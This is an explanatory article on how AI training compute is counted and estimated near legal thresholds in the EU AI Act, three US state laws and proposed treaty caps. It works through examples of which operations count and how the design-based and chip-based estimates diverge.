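# Measuring AI training compute close to a legal threshold

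## Compute thresholds, caps and halts

A compute threshold is a legal rule under which the treatment of an AI model depends on how much arithmetic went into training it. The arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois have legislated one at 10^26, and several draft treaties would forbid training above some level between 10^24 and 10^27. Developers calculate the total from the model's design or infer it from records of chip use, and both methods can give wrong results.

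Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in the EU, and its engineers estimate that training will take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the estimate is accurate and complete, the developer has nothing to report under that rule. But if it is 12% too low or leaves out a stage of the work, the model exceeds the threshold and the developer takes on a set of legal duties.

### The units and the stages of training

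FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the speed of a chip or cluster. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The developer above would need about 48,000 such chip-weeks, or 4,800 chips for ten weeks, and in practice more, because real training reaches only part of a chip's top speed.

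People who write about whole data centres often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a later and faster design) that would give the same capacity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days as the time 16 H100s need to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is just under 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, a thousand H100s would finish the developer's run in about 104 days.

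A training run is one continuous period in which software adjusts a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) in response to data. The largest run is usually pre-training, which uses a very broad body of text and other material. Post-training then adapts the model for use, through stages such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers, and it runs on the same chips and also consumes FLOP. Training thresholds mostly exclude it, although the EU counts the generation of synthetic training data.

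Post-training can push a developer at 90% of a threshold over it. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. If pre-training used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, an extra 1% would bring the total to 9.09 × 10^24, still below a 10^25 threshold, while an extra 14% would bring it to 1.026 × 10^25, above the threshold. They recommended that regulators count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning happens repeatedly, often at other companies. The EU and the three states count both.

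### Why regulators count compute

Laws use compute as the threshold largely for practical reasons. Developers plan such expensive training runs in advance, so they can calculate the compute before training starts, and legal duties can begin before the model exists. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler, assuming an H100 at $1.80 an hour, estimated that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can often lower a benchmark score without much reducing the model's real abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, emphasizes timing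 most, arguing that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. However, compute tracks capability only roughly, since better data or algorithms can make a smaller run produce a stronger model.

### Filter thresholds

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter". A model trained with more FLOP than the threshold is reported or examined more closely. The EU also uses a threshold for online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users.

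According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk", unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider of such a model has extra duties to evaluate it, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can use the same notice to argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties lapse when it informs the provider; otherwise they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

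The Commission can still designate a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, also apply, because the Commission's rough marker for those duties is 10^23 FLOP.

American legislators set the threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, repeat the phrase. Lawyers' summaries tend to shorten it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency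 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, for example, gives all three thresholds in FLOP. Integer operations count toward the American thresholds, whereas the European definition names only floating-point operations. Most training still uses floating-point numbers, so for now the difference has little practical effect.

In all three states a developer above 10^26 may go ahead with the run, but it must meet requirements that are mostly about disclosure. California requires it to publish a transparency report when it releases the model and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours for the incident report. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York also bars these large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in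 the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This differs from a licence because the developer files the statement and nobody has to approve the model. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois adds yearly independent audits, which, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, the other two laws do not require.

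The Californian definition covers anyone who has begun training and has used, "or intends to use", enough computing power to qualify. A developer who plans to cross the threshold can therefore come under the law before crossing it.

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government of models above that level and to share safety test results. Pistillo and colleagues call it the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Some later proposals added a cost test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, required that the compute also cost more than $100 million, and so did New York's law in its original form, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At Heim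 and Koessler's prices, the cost test would have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26, and higher each year as chips got cheaper. New York's final version follows California's later law and drops the cost test.

### Caps

A cap makes training above a set amount of compute illegal, and the developer cannot get an exception by arguing that a particular model is harmless. So far, caps exist only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require advance approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards, and separately cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low enough that an existing Chinese reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, would exceed the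 main cap. The paper estimates that its training used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the permitted maximum.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds of three more proposals. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap training at 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would cap it at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25, and Anthony Aguirre proposes the same two figures. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans also limit the speed of a computing cluster, to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively, which makes them differ more than their shared cap suggests. Running at full speed, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would reach the cap in a little under four months, while one at Miotti's limit would need more than three years. Miotti's speed limit therefore does much to keep training below the cap, and an inspector can check a speed limit by counting chips.

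The developer's figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be nine times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Under the other three plans, it would be 10% below the threshold, as it is in Europe.

| Rule | Level | Kind | What crossing it means | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Filter | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk; notice within two weeks | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
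| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Filter | Transparency and incident reports; more for large developers | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Filter | Similar, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Filter | Similar, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
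| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Filter | Notice to the federal government, with test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Cap, within a halt | Breach of treaty | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Cap | Breach of treaty | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP; licence from 10^25 | Cap | Breach of treaty | Proposal |
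| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; licence from 10^25 | Cap | Breach of treaty | Proposal |

Heim and Koessler's reasoning is an argument against all four caps. They argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. A flat prohibition is about as final as a consequence can be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and his co-authors work, grants that the measure is crude and that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would take. But it concludes from this that the cap should be set well below today's frontier models, and accepts that the world will go without some useful ones. The institute's case is stronger if a single model over the line could do irreversible harm, but weak otherwise.

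Measurement errors matter more when a compute threshold is a cap than when it is a filter. A wrong figure at a filter creates some paperwork for a developer, or delays a review that the Commission can still open by designating the model. The same error at a cap puts a lawful developer in breach of a treaty, or lets someone finish a model that the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Halts

A halt is a general stop to the training of more capable AI, usually with some small or older uses still allowed. In the simplest kind of halt, legality depends on what the chips are being used for. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a halt, and their monitors would first distinguish inference on existing models from the training of new ones. People could keep using any model that predates the agreement, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

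But the draft also lets ordinary users train below 10^22 FLOP, and it invites exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Because some training remains legal, the treaty still needs FLOP thresholds to define how much is allowed. It is meant as a halt, but much of its mechanism is a cap on compute. It also restricts research into better algorithms, which counting operations would not detect.

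Under a stricter halt that banned all new training, an inspector would not need to distinguish a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, since both are plainly training. The inspector would instead have to recognise training when the operator calls it something else, which is not obviously easier. It is unclear whether a rule based on the amount of compute needs finer measurement than one based on the kind of activity.

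## Which operations count towards the total

The developer in the earlier example put its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose this consists of 8 × 10^24 for pre-training and 1 × 10^24 for post-training, and that the developer also spent 1.5 × 10^24 having an older model write practice problems for the new one to learn from. Engineers working honestly from the same accurate logs could disagree about whether writing the problems counts as part of training the new model. If it counts, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. Otherwise the total stays at 9 × 10^24, which is under it.

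When the rule for which operations count is unclear, people can disagree about the total without making a measurement error, because there is no agreed correct number. Better records can reduce a measurement error, such as misjudging how heavily the chips were used, but they can't settle which operations to count.

In the EU, the rule starts from recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. It defines cumulative compute as the computation used across activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Synthetic data is training material produced by a model, such as the practice problems above. The details are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines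 don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The clearest example is the compute used for parameter updates during pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

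The annex has two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the total covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it covers the full cumulative amount. If the practice problems of the developer above are private, it therefore has two correct totals. It compares 9 × 10^24 with the rough marker of 10^23 for general-purpose models, and 1.05 × 10^25 with the threshold of 10^25. Its model is well above the lower marker under either definition. But a small model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP of parameter updates and 2 × 10^22 of synthetic data would be below that marker under the narrow definition and above it under the broad one.

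Synthetic data counts towards the cumulative total if the public can't access it, and the count includes samples that the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. In the worked example, if the developer had kept one problem in ten and counted only those, the synthetic data would add 1.5 × 10^23 rather than 1.5 × 10^24. The total would be 9.15 × 10^24, and the model would fall below the threshold.

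If a developer averages the weights (effectively the parameters) of several models into one, or starts a new model from the weights of an old one, the Commission also adds the compute used to produce the earlier weights to the new model's total. Without this rule, a developer could reset the count to zero at the start of each stage.

California's SB 53 has a shorter rule. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. It therefore treats later stages much as the EU does, but its definition does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples or models that teach other models. If a developer in California used ten times as much compute at each stage as the developer above, to suit the higher threshold, it could not tell from the statute's definition alone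 whether the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP used on practice problems was part of training.

### What the Commission leaves out

The annex also lists six kinds of compute that developers "need not" include. This wording lets a cautious developer include them anyway, so two companies could both follow the guidelines and report different totals. The Commission adds that the list may change as the technology does.

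The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is excluded. If the developer's practice problems are public, the total in the worked example is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the chips did the same work and the model learned the same things. The Commission's reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for text collected from the web, where a developer can't tell which pages a model wrote or how much compute it took. It makes much less sense for data the developer generated itself, since it has the logs. Publishing the data does have a drawback for the developer, because competitors can then use it too.

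The distinction between public and private data was added late. Three months earlier, the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, had published a draft in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) that proposed counting synthetic data whether or not it was public. The AI Office recognised that a developer who gets data from someone else may not know how many samples the supplier rejected, and it would have accepted a documented estimate. Under the draft, the worked example comes to 1.05 × 10^25 whether the data is public or not. A developer who planned a run around the draft in May 2025 could have found in July that the same run was under the threshold.

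Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) don't count if they are purely diagnostic, but it can be hard to tell whether they are. For example, if a developer tests a half-trained model, finds that it is bad at geometry and adds more geometry to the training data, the test has helped to choose that data and has arguably contributed to the model's capabilities.

Failed experiments don't count either, nor does exploratory research that leads to better training techniques. The Commission excludes compute that helped only through lessons people learned from it. This exclusion is hard to apply alongside the rule on discarded samples. If a developer generates a million samples and uses none of them, the attempt is a failed experiment and adds nothing to the total, but if it keeps a thousand, the compute for all million counts. A developer who generates data in many small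 batches therefore has to decide, without guidance from the annex, whether each rejected batch was a separate failed experiment or part of one larger effort.

Compute used to train auxiliary models is also excluded. The usual example is a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. But running the reward model to score millions of answers seems to count under the general rule, because the scores shape the parameter updates.

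In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent". Developers likewise need not count the parent's training.

Recomputation, the last item, is done only to save memory. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data from its first layer to its last, and a backward pass, in which the software works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when needed. The forward pass accounts for about a third of the operations in the two passes combined, so repeating all of it adds about a third. A run that counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP without recomputation could therefore involve as many as 1.2 × 10^25 on the chips.

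The Commission doesn't explain why it excludes recomputation, but one good reason is that counting it would penalise developers with less memory. Two developers who train the same model on the same data get essentially the same result, even if only one of them recomputes to save memory. Because of the exclusion, a developer with a complete record of the chips' operations still has to subtract the recomputation to get training compute in the legal sense.

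### Inclusion by default

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a more systematic rule by outside experts. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that regulators count everything by default and exempt only what meets clear criteria. The experts reason that a list of included techniques would need constant revision because nobody can predict which techniques developers will use next. For example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute for post-training, a larger share than they say they would probably have expected a year earlier. They also want different companies to produce comparable figures.

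Erben and colleagues count computation from a doubtful technique if that computation directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They use the second criterion to distinguish computation that is useful only to the model in training from computation that produces things other developers could reuse, such as a dataset.

Erben and colleagues' clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the move afterwards took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the training step would capture about 0.2% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count all of it, because the games were tailored to the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different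 program. The same reasoning applies to a language model that writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones.

The Commission's narrower definition is also ambiguous in this case. AlphaGo Zero's search doesn't itself change any parameters, so a literal reader might say it doesn't contribute "directly" to parameter updates. But Erben and colleagues use nearly the same phrase and include the search.

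By contrast, Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, whether public or private, because a dataset keeps its value for other models. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count. Under their rule, the worked example totals 9 × 10^24 in every case, provided the practice problems are reusable. The AI Office's draft therefore puts the model over the threshold, while their rule puts it below. Under the final guidelines, the result depends on whether the data is public.

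A practical argument for leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data is that an auditor can't work it out from the finished dataset. A developer might generate 10 answers or 100 and keep only the best, so the same training example can take very different amounts of compute to produce. This is a serious problem with purchased data, but a developer can log what it generates itself. The recital's wording also supports the Commission's position that this compute counts.

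Auxiliary models are harder to classify. Erben and colleagues work through the example of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Several outside models and an earlier version of Tülu wrote the answers, and another model graded them. The developers then calculated how likely the earlier version was to give each answer, and used these probabilities in training. Generating and grading the answers doesn't count towards the total because the results are reusable, but calculating the probabilities does because they are useless for any other model. The probabilities and the final training step together took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the model's original training, so the total is the same to four significant figures whether or not they are included.

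If a developer only runs a finished auxiliary model, the operations used to run it generally count towards the total, but those used earlier to train it don't. If two models improve each other during training, Erben and colleagues count the training of both. The Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models has no exception for this case.

There is more disagreement about mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and only the few that process a given piece of data perform operations that count. But a developer can build the experts from models that it trained separately. Suppose it combines ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office's draft explicitly added the components, which gives 2 × 10^25, and the final rule on inherited weights leads to the same sum. Erben and colleagues would instead use the largest component, which gives 2 × 10^24.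 They argue that combining models mostly uses abilities the models already have and does not necessarily create new ones.

That may be true of capability when the models are first joined. But it is a weak rule for a threshold, because a developer could put a lot of training into the smaller components without raising the total. Erben and colleagues mention this risk, but say there is no evidence of anyone doing this and that regulators could switch to summing the components' compute if it happened. Waiting for evidence is reasonable at a filter threshold, but risky under a cap.

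Erben and colleagues also propose that developers should not have to track small items in detail if these together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. They point out that thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so an omission of this size rarely matters. It matters a great deal, however, for runs close to a threshold. If the untracked part also drops out of the reported total, as their wording suggests, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with 19% in small items would be reported as 9.7 × 10^24, which is below a threshold of 10^25.

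### Testing the distillation exclusion

A second invented developer trains a parent model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. It then uses another 1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private outputs from the parent, and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model on them. The Commission's rule excludes the parent's training compute from the student's total but includes the compute used to generate the private outputs. The student's total is therefore 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold.

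Now suppose the developer instead makes the small model by deleting the parent's less useful parameters and training what is left with the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP on the same outputs. This model has inherited weights, so the parent's compute counts and the total is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule alone makes this total seven times the other small model's, although the developer used the same compute for both and they might be about equally capable.

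There are still good reasons for the exclusion. The parent is over the threshold itself, so it still gets scrutiny. If every student's total included its parent's compute, a model small enough to run on a phone could be presumed to match the most advanced systems. And as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to calculate what share of a teaching model's training compute ends up as capability in another model. Counting any fraction between none and all of it would therefore be arbitrary.

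Excluding the parent's training compute means that the student's total understates its capability. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP will usually be better if it learned from a much stronger parent. In the EU this is tolerable, because the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold. The problem is more serious for a treaty that caps training compute. Nobody could lawfully train a new parent above the cap, but if the treaty let people keep older models above it and copied the distillation exclusion, developers could keep distilling those models into new ones without counting the older models' training compute.

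### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can store floating-point numbers in longer or shorter formats. A 32-bit number (FP32) is more precise than a 16-bit one (FP16), which is more precise than an 8-bit one (FP8). Each halving of the length typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

Using lower-precision numbers somewhat weakens the link between compute and cost. Suppose a cluster performs 9 × 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks using 16-bit numbers. If 8-bit numbers doubled its top speed and it reached the same share of that speed, it would perform 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would rent the same chips for the same time but end up well over the threshold. The 8-bit operations are also less precise, so it isn't obvious that they should count in full.

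Since a threshold is meant to be a rough measure of capability, counting all operations equally seems better than weighting them by length, which would count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. Models seem to lose little from the shorter formats. Erben and colleagues report that if two models train with the same number of operations, one in FP32 and the other in FP16, the FP32 model is only marginally better, and they apply the same conclusion to FP8. If that is right, a weighted count would understate the low-precision model. The run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations would count as 9 × 10^24 and fall under the threshold, although the model would be nearly as capable as one trained entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. An equal count is also simpler, since a developer can calculate it from the model's design without recording which format was used at each moment of a run that mixes several.

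The argument gets weaker as numerical precision falls. BitNet is an experimental design that reduces a model's weights to a single bit, so that additions replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs, which fits the equal-count rule. But they then estimate that number by dividing the usual count by 38.3, the ratio of the energy used. An addition may need far less energy than a multiplication, but it is still one operation. On their estimate, a run that would normally count as 10^26 FLOP would shrink to about 2.6 × 10^24, and a model well above the European threshold would appear to be far below it.

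Very low precision could also make the American laws' mention of integer operations matter in practice, because arithmetic on one-bit weights does not have to use floating-point numbers. If large training runs moved to integer arithmetic, those operations would still count in the three states, but a developer in the EU could argue that most of its training did not count.

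## How training compute is estimated and how far the estimates err

The 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training in the worked example could come from a model with 100 billion parameters that processed 13.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer can calculate the total from those two numbers. It can also multiply the chip time in its records, for example 3,350 H100s running for ten weeks, by the speed at which the chips worked. The two methods have different sources of error, and when applied to the published figures for one small model, they give totals that differ by a factor of ten.

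### Counting from the model's design

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. The forward pass therefore takes two operations per parameter, or 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass because the software does two calculations at each layer. One finds how the model's error would change if each of the layer's parameters changed, which shows how to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the software needs to do the same calculations for the preceding layer. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass through that layer, so the backward pass comes to 4N operations per token. Adjusting the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but it happens only once per large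 batch of tokens, so estimates usually omit it.

The two passes together take 6N FLOP per token. If a model trains on D tokens, its training compute C is therefore about

C = 6 × N × D

The European Commission applies this formula to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters that trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Another model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens of training text 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Counting the text only once would make the estimate 164 times too small.

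A developer can also get an estimate wrong by a factor of two by mixing conventions for counting operations. Chips can do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, and some software counts the pair as one operation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, counts the pair as two, because chip makers usually do so when they state a chip's speed.

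The formula is most accurate for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. If the developer's model had a trillion parameters, with 100 billion active, the correct total would still be 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full trillion would give ten times that.

Some parameters, such as embeddings, involve almost no arithmetic because the software just looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and got 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. The simple formula gives about 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more, mainly because some 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are embeddings. Embeddings make up a much smaller share of the parameters in very large models.

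The formula also omits most of the operations in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. Each layer represents a token as a list of w numbers, where w is the model's width. For every earlier token, attention takes about 4w operations, half to compare the two tokens and half to blend in information from the earlier one. In a text of L tokens, the average token has about L/2 before it, so attention takes about 2wL operations per token in each layer. A standard layer has about 12w² parameters, for which the formula counts 24w² operations per token in the forward pass. The ratio of omitted to counted operations is therefore about L/(12w), which grows with the length of the text.

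For a model with a width of 16,000, attention adds about 4% to the compute if the texts are 8,000 tokens long, but 68% if they are 131,000 tokens long. Long texts are usually a small part of training. Erben and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and spent about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens. For this model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed count.

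The Commission recommends the simple formula only for large models. In a footnote, it defines "large" as having many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The derivation above suggests that it should have used the model's width instead of the number of parameters. As written, a model with a billion parameters counts as large even with a context of 100 million tokens, where attention would make up nearly all the arithmetic.

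Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model generates many answers, and the software then trains it on some or all of them. Generation takes only forward passes, at 2N operations per token, while training takes the full 6N. Suppose the model generates 100 answers of equal length and the software trains it on 10. For each token of an answer's length, generation takes 200N operations and training takes 60N. Applying the formula only to those 10 answers would count 60N of the 260N operations, or 23%. For fine-tuning, the formula can overcount. If the developer freezes some parameters, the software doesn't have to work out how to adjust them, so each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six.

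### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieved. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%.

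*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) calculates that one H100 can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, based on its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 16-bit training. The Commission also works from chip-hours to estimate the compute of a model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's estimate is 6.5 × 10^23, about half of that. It doesn't state the utilisation for this example, but refers to an earlier example in which it assumed 50% for an image model trained on A100s. Half the theoretical maximum is a plausible guess for a well-run cluster, but nobody measured the utilisation for this model.

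Choosing the wrong peak speed can double the result. Nvidia advertises a second peak for the H100, about twice as high, which assumes sparsity, meaning the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. Epoch AI's guide treats this figure as relevant only to inference. The 8-bit peak is also about double the 16-bit peak, so the developer has to know which format the run used. If one chip handles 16-bit training and 8-bit inference at the same time, its utilisation log doesn't separate them. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format in such cases, and accept that this may overstate the total.

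Utilisation has more than one definition. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the training calculation requires. Engineers find it by multiplying 6N by the number of tokens processed per second and dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputation. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 2N + 2N + 4N = 8N operations per token, and the total becomes 8ND instead of 6ND. HFU is then a third higher than MFU, so a run with an MFU of 40% would have an HFU of about 53%.

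The EU's rules let developers leave out recomputation, so a developer who wants the legal total should use model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which excludes it. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) includes recomputation, and would overstate the total by a third if the developer recomputed everything, or by less if it recomputed only some layers. The Commission's formula uses the term "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure to use. Common monitoring software uses the same term for the share of time a chip is doing any work. If a chip is busy 80% of the time but reaches only 40% of its peak speed, putting the monitor's figure into the formula would double the total.

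Estimating compute from MFU can be circular. An engineer who calculates MFU from the model's design has already used N and the number of tokens per second, so multiplying it by the chips' peak speed and running time cancels the hardware figures and gives 6ND again. The two methods are independent only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as the chips' own counters or an earlier run. Otherwise, a mistake about the number of active parameters would affect both totals equally, and they would still agree.

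### Real models

The Commission doesn't name its examples, but the model with 3.8 billion parameters matches Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. According to a copy of the model's documentation in Replicate's *Model Summary*, Microsoft trained it on 512 H100s for seven days. For an updated version from June 2024, Microsoft's *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct* lists ten days on the same number of chips and 4.9 trillion tokens. The example with 370,000 H100-hours matches Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens. Both methods can therefore be tried on all three models.

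| Model | Total from 6ND | H100-hours | Utilisation implied by 6ND | Total from chips, assuming 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, early 2024 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 86,000 | 25% | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Phi-3 Mini, June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 123,000 | 26% | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10^22 | 370,000 | 5% | 6.6 × 10^23 |

For both versions of Phi-3 Mini, assuming 50% utilisation gives about twice the compute of the 6ND estimate, which is based on the model's design. The 6ND estimate implies utilisation of about 25%, which is low but believable, so the 50% assumption is probably wrong. Applying the first version's implied utilisation to the second gives a total only about 4% below 6ND. The close match is partly luck, since Microsoft reports training times in whole days, but it suggests that utilisation measured on a similar run gives a much better estimate than a typical value.

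The gap for Llama 3.2 1B is much bigger, and an MFU of 5% is hard to believe for a company with Meta's experience. More likely, 6ND leaves out part of the computation. Meta made the model by pruning, which means deleting parameters from a larger model, and trained it on outputs from models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. If some of the 370,000 hours went to a model that was still larger than 1.23 billion parameters, the formula would miss most of that arithmetic. Running the two bigger models probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Meta lists 86,000 hours for that separately. The published figures aren't detailed enough to confirm the cause.

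In two of the three cases, the choice of method also determines whether the total falls above or below the Commission's 10^23 marker for general-purpose models. The Commission put the first Phi-3 Mini below the marker with one method and Llama 3.2 1B above it with the other. Swapping the methods would have put Phi-3 Mini above the marker and Llama 3.2 1B below it.

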